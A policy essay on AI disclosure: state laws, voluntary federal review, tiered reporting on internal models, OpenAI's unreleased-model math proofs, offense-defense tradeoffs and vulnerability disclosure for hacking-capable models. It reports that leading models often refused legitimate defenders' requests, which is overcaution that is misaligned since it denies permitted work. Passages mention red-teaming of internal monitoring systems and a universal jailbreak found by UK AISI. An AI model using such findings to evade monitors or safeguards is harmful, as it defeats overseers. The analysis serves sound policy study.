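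Some parts of the frontier AI laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013, because they require judgments on a disputed subject rather than facts such as the size of a dataset. One example is a company's assessment of whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with X Corp., Musk's social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express opinions on controversial questions. California could answer that SB 53 lets a developer write its own framework and conclude that its models are safe. A requirement to give short notice that a model had passed a defined threshold on a standard test would be easier to defend, because the notice would be closer to a statement of fact.

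### The voluntary alternative

Supporters of discretion can point to much that developers already do voluntarily. Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. xAI publishes test results for its models, including how often they show political bias, which its lawyers describe as the kind of information consumers actually want. Developers also decide for themselves who can use a dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic limited Mythos to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and in June extended access to another 150 organisations.

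The federal government has mostly encouraged this approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It opens by attributing America's lead in AI partly to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead.

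The order invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to a month before public release, so that officials can check for risks to national security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which represents xAI in the California case, notes that developers can decline and the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

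McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The agencies would also use this process to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, the public may never learn how a model performed. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's terms, which also promise developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property.

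The administration did not publish its voluntary framework at first. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to release it. A company may have good reasons to keep its model's weaknesses confidential, but those reasons don't justify the government withholding the terms on which it reviews models.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. An auditor might well find problems that a company's own staff missed, but the public will not see the auditor's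 report to the board unless the company chooses to publish it.

### Selective disclosure and withdrawn promises

Critics of discretion reply that companies can choose which accurate results to publish. Suppose a developer tests a model for 20 dangers, finds that its safeguards work against 12 of them, and publishes only those 12 results. Everything it publishes may be accurate. The developer might be liable for fraud if it implied that it had run no other tests, but probably not if it simply left them out. Readers who don't know about the other eight tests have no reason to infer bad results from the developer's silence. If DeepMind's former employees are right, DeepMind chose which research papers to publish in much the same way.

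Companies can also withdraw their promises. OpenAI had retreated from its founding promise of openness by the time it launched GPT-4, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Competition makes such reversals more likely. If a company loses business to rivals that disclose nothing, its directors will eventually question whether it should keep disclosing. A mandate would require those rivals to disclose too, which may be one reason some developers have supported disclosure laws.

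### Government power to publish business secrets

Governments have also published companies' secrets for a long time. Morten (2023), in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, describes how Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found deadly contamination in 1941 in sulfathiazole, a best-selling antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop had put the tablet machines for two drugs next to each other, so workers could easily mix them up. It falsely told the FDA that the problem affected a single lot, and falsely told customers that the fault was less serious than it was.

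The FDA issued a press release that included details of the manufacturing process Winthrop had tried to keep secret. Winthrop changed its methods and replaced many of its executives. The FDA then required manufacturing controls across the industry, and these developed into the standards drug makers follow today. A warning alone that some tablets were contaminated would have protected patients, but the details also showed other manufacturers what to avoid.

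Morten argues that most major federal regulators, including the FDA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, can legally publish at least some of the trade secrets they hold. The most important exception is the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress has barred from doing so. Morten disagrees with the many officials and scholars who believe that trade-secret law generally forbids publication. In his view, the Takings Clause can make disclosure expensive for the government but doesn't prohibit it.

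This is a good answer to the claim that a trade secret must always outweigh the public's interest in knowing about a danger. It doesn't show that publication is usually wise, and Morten warns that careless disclosure can harm whole industries. Also, regulators can publish only the information they have. The FDA learned about Winthrop's machines because it had inspectors, but under the June order an AI developer can decline to take part.

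The order's promise of confidentiality may also expose the government to claims for compensation. In the Monsanto case, the company's claim was strongest for data it had submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. If a voluntary review found that a model was dangerous, officials could probably still warn the public in general terms. But if they published technical details, as the FDA did in 1941, the developer could cite the promise that had persuaded it to hand over the model and seek compensation.

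## The case for giving different audiences different information

Supporters of tiered disclosure think a law can make a danger public without revealing how to cause it. The public would learn that a capability exists and how risky it is. Regulators would get the evidence, and only vetted people would see the methods or use the model.

The idea behind giving different audiences different information is differential disclosure, which means releasing information in whatever way helps good actors most relative to bad ones. Often the best way is to tell everyone. Secrecy prevents no misuse if nobody wants to misuse a finding, or if those who do can't act on it. If criminals already know about a finding, publication lets everyone else catch up. And some warnings have to reach too many people to be given selectively.

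In other cases, information can be sent only to the people who need it, and this is clearly better. Suppose a company finds that its model can guide a novice through making a toxin from chemicals that are easy to buy. Chemical suppliers need to know which orders to watch for. A regulator needs the test results to judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and voters need to know that the model poses this kind of risk. Almost nobody needs the recipe. Publishing the list of chemicals would help suppliers no more than sending it to them privately, and it would tell a poisoner what to buy.

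Even the information released to the public can do harm. Al-Qaeda reportedly became interested in biological weapons after learning that American officials were worried about them. Differential disclosure therefore doesn't mean the public should always be told about a capability, and people who accept the principle can still disagree about how much each side would gain from a particular announcement.

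### What to disclose about models in internal use

Charnock and colleagues have worked out what tiered disclosure might look like for models that companies use internally. They list 15 questions in four categories for developers to answer, and consider what could go wrong with each kind of answer.

| Category | Example question | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far is the internal model ahead of the public ones in areas such as hacking? | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps and follow the pace of progress | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only general figures on computing |
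| Usage | How long does the model work without human direction? | Outsiders can estimate how far an accident might spread | The answers expose private working methods or attract criticism | Publish a general description; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | How has the company tried to defeat its own safeguards? | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn to evade the safeguards | Publish a redacted account; send the rest through secure channels |
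| Governance | Who can use the model, and for what? | Outsiders can judge the risk of misuse by insiders | Companies may avoid examining their own practices too closely | Publish a summary; let third parties review the details in confidence |

In the third category, Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch it misbehaving. A company can publish more about the training because describing it usually reveals no specific weakness, whereas a description of a monitoring system might show people how to get past it. They cite David Rein of the evaluator METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic got this outside scrutiny without having to publish the design of its defences.

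Their treatment of reputation is less convincing. They count embarrassment among the risks of disclosure, and suggest confidential reviews partly because these make companies more cooperative. That may be true, but Reagan's 1982 order forbade officials to classify information in order to prevent embarrassment. A confidential review benefits a company most when its safeguards are weak, which is also when secrecy could harm the public most.

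Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report on internal use, published every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. To define a significant change, they point to a proposal that companies should report again whenever something invalidates their previous safety case. A large jump in capability would call for a full report, but if little had changed in a quarter, a short confirmation of that might be enough.

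They recognise that companies may not answer all 15 questions, and pick out four that they think would be valuable and take little effort to answer. A company would say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, and what safeguards it uses. It would also say what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. If that share fell from 90% to 10% in a year, publishing it would give outsiders important information about who was building the next model while revealing very little to rivals about how it was built.

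### A disclosure ladder for safety research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a similar system, with four levels, for researchers who claim to have made AI safer.

- **Level 0:** the researcher publishes the code, the evaluation method, the overall results and, where the law allows, the data.
- **Level 1:** the researcher publishes the same material with dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks removed, and records why.
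- **Level 2:** vetted outsiders get the sensitive material so that they can try to replicate or break the result.
- **Level 3:** the researcher announces at once that the material exists and why it is secret, then releases it when the risk has fallen.

The levels don't form a strict order, because the last one restricts when people see the material rather than who sees it. A researcher could sensibly use levels 2 and 3 together, giving a dangerous result to vetted outsiders now and to everyone in two years.

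Navaie wants to separate evidence that a claim is true from the means of reproducing a dangerous capability. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. The comparison works well for many safety tests, but less well when the evidence is itself dangerous. For example, the most convincing proof that a prompt defeats a model's safeguards is the prompt itself, and if a researcher redacts it, readers have to take the result on trust.

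Level 2 is meant to solve this problem, but it would require a large change in how researchers work. In a pilot study, Navaie looked for independent checks of the central claims of ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals compatible with human values. He found no replication, outside audit or external attack on any of them. The sample was small and he coded it alone, and he estimates that the true rate of such checks could be as high as 28%.

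### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is a useful test of tiered disclosure because the company published a great deal of a model's output but kept the model private. No disclosure law required it to publish the output.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing open math problems. It didn't say which ones or when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't verify the claim. They knew only roughly what the model could supposedly do.

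OpenAI then consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians and physicists from universities and institutes. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives AGMAI legal and technical support. The group takes no payment, publishes its recommendations and has no power over any company's decisions. It surveyed mathematicians, received over 600 replies, and published its advice as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use. If companies carried on anyway, it asked them to publish results promptly and disclose the model, prompts and computing power, as Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports.

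On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts online, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

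The table shows what the public received and what a tiered system could have added. The last two columns are illustrative, since no regulator or outside evaluator is known to have had this access.

| Item | What the public got | What regulators could get | What vetted experts could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability | A vague claim in September, then the results in October | Early notice, with test results for dangerous abilities in other fields | A chance to test the claim before the company announces it |
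| The proofs | All 722 manuscripts, many with Lean versions | Little of use to them | Early copies, to find errors before publication |
| Failed attempts | The approximate number of problems | A full list with outcomes | The same list, and a sample to rerun |
| Prompts and computing power | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result | Complete records | Complete records, under a confidentiality agreement |
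| The model's reasoning | Summaries for ten families | Full logs on request | Full logs, to look for borrowed ideas |
| The model | Nothing, and no release date | Access for safety tests | Supervised use |

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for specific problems. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line telling the model to solve the problem even if it is "open", so at least part of a prompt became public.

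A reader can check a proof without knowing who or what wrote it, so OpenAI could keep the model secret and still let outsiders test the mathematics. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. This disagreement makes the case weaker evidence for the value of public checking than it first appears.

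Claims about the model are much harder to check than the proofs. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%, but this is only a guess, because several families might have come from one problem and OpenAI might have left out solutions it thought were minor.

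Giving a vetted evaluator access could settle much of this without a public release. The evaluator could pick 60 of the published results at random and rerun the original prompts on the same version of the model. If the model could reproduce only 95% of its results, it would reproduce all 60 less than 5% of the time (0.95^60 is about 0.046). A perfect score would therefore be good evidence for OpenAI's claim, and the evaluator could publish the score without revealing the prompts.

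An auditor might also help with a dispute between OpenAI and two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas in an earlier solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied the allegation, but only the company has the records that could show who is right.

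Tiers would also have helped with the volume of material. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts related to his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Specialists could have examined the others in the meantime, though OpenAI would have lost a few weeks and some publicity.

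Mathematics is an easy case in one respect, because a wrong or badly written proof rarely hurts anyone. The manuscripts can show whether outsiders can trust a company's claims about a secret model, but not whether a tiered system would keep a dangerous method from spreading.

### Whether regulators can be trusted with the evidence

Each additional recipient of a document could leak it. If ten offices hold a document, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will. A law can reduce this risk by limiting each office to what it needs, and by keeping the most dangerous material on the company's premises, as Illinois allows for its audits. Because companies leak too, the extra risk should be judged against the risk that already exists.

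A regulator may also be too weak to use what it learns. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version. Despite the institute's expertise and privileged access, OpenAI had no obligation to listen to it and alone decided to release the model.

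Transformer could criticise this arrangement because the facts were public. If the institute had reported to ministers in confidence, nobody outside would have known that the final safeguards were unchecked. The same problem would arise with a regulator that had grown too close to the companies it oversaw, perhaps because its staff relied on them for information or hoped to work for them later. The regulator could partly remedy this by publishing what it asked for, whether it received it and what it decided, while keeping the evidence secret. Voters could then at least see if it had received a warning and done nothing.

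### Whether vetting favours insiders

Vetting tends to select people with established reputations. AGMAI's members include some of the best-known mathematicians in the world, and their terms were unusually good. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the members signed nothing restricting what they could say publicly or whose advice they could seek, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

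Even so, the group didn't judge the October release itself, but left mathematicians in general to decide how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post highly critical of the release, objects that AGMAI's members were the people best placed to make that judgment. A company can gain credibility from consulting respected outsiders even if it ignores their main request, and OpenAI did continue testing advanced problems on its private model.

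Some critics will refuse to take part. The Indian Express' *Mathematicians did not ask for this* reports that members of the Association for Human Mathematics pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, and that the association has urged other mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. If those mathematicians stop, the experts who still work with the company will probably be more sympathetic to it than mathematicians as a whole.

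Privileged access is valuable because a mathematician who sees unpublished results early gets a head start on the next paper. AGMAI has warned of a two-tier system in which AI companies advance faster than everyone else in the field. Vetting would give a few more people this access. An independent body could spread the advantage more widely by choosing and rotating the reviewers. Navaie wants researchers to disclose any access to models, data or computing power that an independent team wouldn't have, so that readers can take it into account.

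### Whether the public can check a summary

OpenAI's September announcement was a summary that outsiders could not check, and most public summaries of safety evidence have the same weakness. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models. They think the incentive to do so is weak, because a published statement leaves a record that regulators can use if it proves false. But regulators can use that record only if somebody discovers the truth, which is least likely for a model that never leaves the company.

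Their better answer is outside verification. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each since given METR access to their most capable internal models, for the first assessment of internal risks across several companies. An evaluator with such access could read the full evidence and state publicly whether the company's summary had left out anything important. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not the company alone. The evaluator would need the right to publish an unfavourable opinion without the company's permission, because otherwise its silence would be the only sign that something was wrong.

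### Who decides what is sensitive

Charnock and colleagues leave this decision to the companies until the risks of disclosing each kind of information are clearer. This is a large concession because a company that can label anything sensitive has nearly as much discretion as it would without a disclosure law.

Navaie offers a more demanding procedure. A committee would approve each restriction, with at least three members, including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. They would have to record five things:

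1. who might misuse the material, how, and on what scale
2. how likely the misuse is, and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
4. which level of the ladder applies
5. when, or under what condition, they will reconsider

If any of the five is missing, the committee should reject the restriction, so the burden falls on the person who wants secrecy. A public log would then list the categories of material withheld, the level, the review date and the names of the people who signed. Under the state laws, a company approves its own redactions and nobody has to sign for them.

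Under this procedure, the lead researcher helps to judge their own request, and Navaie doesn't say who picks the other committee members. In a company, the internal safety team can replace the outside expert if the relevant knowledge is proprietary, but claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named external reviewer. Navaie tested a scoring system for the wider code on eight papers, but that test doesn't show whether the committees would make good decisions. He wrote the code for journals, funders and laboratories, though a legislature could apply the same procedure to redactions in transparency reports.

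The review date may be the most useful part, because information withheld without one tends to stay secret. Delay works especially well for commercial information, since details of a training run may be worth a great deal before a model goes on sale and much less a year later. But a method for making a toxin doesn't become safer with age, so the committee should release it only when a condition is met, such as a treatment becoming available, and accept that the condition may never be met.

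Anyone could challenge a restriction, and a second committee would reconsider it, with at least half its members new to the case. The challenger would have to argue, without having seen the material, that it was harmless. The result would depend mostly on the outside reviewers who had seen it, and therefore on who chose them.

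## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A reviewer who has seen withheld material still has to judge whether publishing it would help attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to make that judgment. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that security researchers publish software flaws so that people can fix them, and that AI researchers should do the same. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own copy to show that holding the model back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had applied a conclusion from computer security to AI without checking whether it fitted.

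The framework covers only deliberate misuse and defences against it. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing.

### What attackers and defenders gain

Publication does little harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers also often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it, and all of them would then publish even when everyone would be safer if none did. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

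Defenders also gain little from the publication of a discovery they would have made anyway. A company like Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it might discover a new way of faking text well before most criminals do. In that case, publication mainly helps the criminals.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers are useless without a large laboratory and years of training, while working attack code for a software flaw may take almost no skill to use. People gain most from a publication when they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe place these people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls into this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea about training models may mostly help expert teams, code helps less skilled programmers, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train it.

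Whether publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether they can turn the knowledge into a fix. Sometimes no good fix exists, and sometimes a fix also helps the attacker. For example, Grover is a system that writes fake news articles, and its developers built a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it could catch, the remaining articles were harder to detect.

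Finally, a fix has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can change its code for every visitor at once, but a landlord has to replace locks by hand. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He knew of no simple and complete remedy other than giving up master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

### Why software flaws are a special case

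Software does well on most of these points. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because this is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw therefore gives attackers less new information than it might seem to, and it gives everyone else a reason to update.

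Publication helps defenders less in biology. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. If a paper explains how to make such a virus, defenders may be unable to use the information. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Social weaknesses can be just as hard to fix. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. That habit is useful, and no software patch can remove it. A company could in theory screen its calls for artificial speech, but it would have to monitor ordinary conversations and put up with false alarms.

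Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They were thinking mostly about fake text and voices. AI models have since become very good at finding flaws in software, the field where the case for disclosure is strongest. However, releasing such a model is different from disclosing a flaw, because a maintainer who learns of one flaw can fix it, but a model that anyone can use will keep finding new ones for attackers as well as defenders.

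### A flaw disclosed at once or after 90 days

Most security researchers publish the flaws they find, but only after a delay. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to issue a fix, and then publishes the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes this process for flaws the company's models find. According to a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner.

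A simple model shows when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose a million computers run a program with a serious flaw. The maintainer takes 14 days to write a patch, which is the average Anthropic gives for serious flaws found by its Mythos Preview model. Each day after that, 10% of the computers still unpatched install the patch. The other numbers are assumptions.

A computer is in danger on any day when it lacks the patch and attackers know about the flaw. The expected number of computer-days in danger is

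*E* = *N* × Σ *D*(*t*) × *U*(*t*)

where *N* is the number of computers, *D*(*t*) is the chance that attackers know about the flaw by day *t*, *U*(*t*) is the share of computers still unpatched, and the sum runs over all days.

If the finder publishes at once, attackers know from the start, so *D*(*t*) is always 1. The average computer is in danger for the 14 days it takes to write the patch and for another 10 days before installing it, for a total of 24 million computer-days across all computers.

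If the finder tells only the maintainer, attackers have to discover the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of finding it each day, or about 9% over 90 days. By the time the finder publishes, more than 99.9% of the computers have the patch. The expected exposure is about 300,000 computer-days, roughly a seventieth of what immediate publication would cause.

The result changes if the maintainer ignores the private report and starts work only when the flaw becomes public, or if attackers are better at finding flaws.

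| Attackers' daily chance of finding the flaw | Published at once | Published after 90 days, maintainer starts at once | Published after 90 days, maintainer waits for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24 million | 0.3 million | 28 million |
| 5% | 24 million | 11 million | 95 million |

At the lower rate of discovery, delaying publication is better on average unless maintainers ignore more than about 86% of private reports. At the higher rate, it is better only if they ignore fewer than about 15%. AI may well raise the rate, because attackers can use it to look for the same flaws. A fixed 90-day delay may then be too long when a maintainer isn't acting on the report.

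The model can overstate the benefit of delay, because attackers can discover a flaw by comparing the patched code with the old code. In a technical post, Anthropic describes using Mythos Preview to turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working attacks. If attackers learned of the flaw as soon as the patch appeared, private disclosure would protect users only while the maintainer was writing the patch, and would still leave about 10 million computer-days of exposure.

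The model also assumes that publicity gets the maintainer working at once, which favors immediate publication. An unpaid volunteer with 50 other reports to read may not be able to start that quickly.

### The limited releases of 2026

Developers have begun to apply a similar delay to whole models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to use the model first. In May it said that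 no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Simon Willison, a software developer who wasn't among the partners, accepted the restriction and called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra in September, but restricted only some of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, then extend them to more defenders through a programme called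 Daybreak Blue.

Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI wouldn't name them. OpenAI also sees selling defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Its stated reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell whether it chose the organisations that most needed the model or those most likely to buy it.

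Anthropic now offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its use in risky areas, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version for vetted security teams and life scientists.

These restrictions also slow some defenders. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused requests from many defenders, and that OpenAI responded by giving vetted users a more permissive version of an earlier model.

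### Whether defenders used the time

Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had much more trouble keeping up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Some asked the company to slow down to give them more time to write patches. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

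Other counts look worse. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated five months into the project that maintainers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so the figure is a fairer measure of the whole process than of the maintainers' work. A finished patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes Anthropic's caution that they may not have.

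Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but doing so made its claims hard to check. Independent tests give some support to the claim that Mythos was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks, though these tests measure skill at carrying out attacks more than at finding flaws.

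Early access therefore helped organisations with the staff to use it, but much of the open-source code that everyone else depends on remained unpatched. Paying more people to write and test patches would probably protect that code better than a longer period of restriction.

### How long restriction lasts

Restricting a model delays access to its capabilities only until someone else releases a similar one. Competitors with closed models may need just weeks to do so. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. UK AISI dates both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to April 2026. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI still controlled who could use it.

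UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in its tests of models released during most of 2025.

In the first of its two kinds of test, the institute gave each model 70 short security tasks, from beginner exercises to problems for experts. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

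The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulations also have no active defenders.

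UK AISI's estimate of the lag between open and closed models doesn't show that criminals would have an open model as good as Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The estimate compares open models with closed ones from before the large jump in April, and UK AISI warns against using it to predict how long open developers will take to repeat that jump. A later joint test with the American government's AI testing centre suggests that open developers still had some way to go. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. Limiting access to the strongest models may lengthen the lag, because rivals can't train their own models on the outputs of one they can't use.

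Four to seven months is long enough for the usual 90-day disclosure period. But in November, nearly seven months after Project Glasswing launched, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported.

### AI help for laboratory novices

The evidence from hacking doesn't show how much a public model would help someone make a biological weapon, because a hacker can immediately run code that a model writes, while a would-be poisoner or bioterrorist also needs practical skill. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, in tests, models outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting laboratory work.

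Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers arranged for the models to run without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

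The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the procedures before getting stuck.

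Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The researchers planned it assuming that about 19% of people without AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 40% of those with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Its null result is therefore evidence against an enormous effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

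The age of the models limits the result further. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which newer and more specialised systems do less often. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a flask and what healthy cells look like. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

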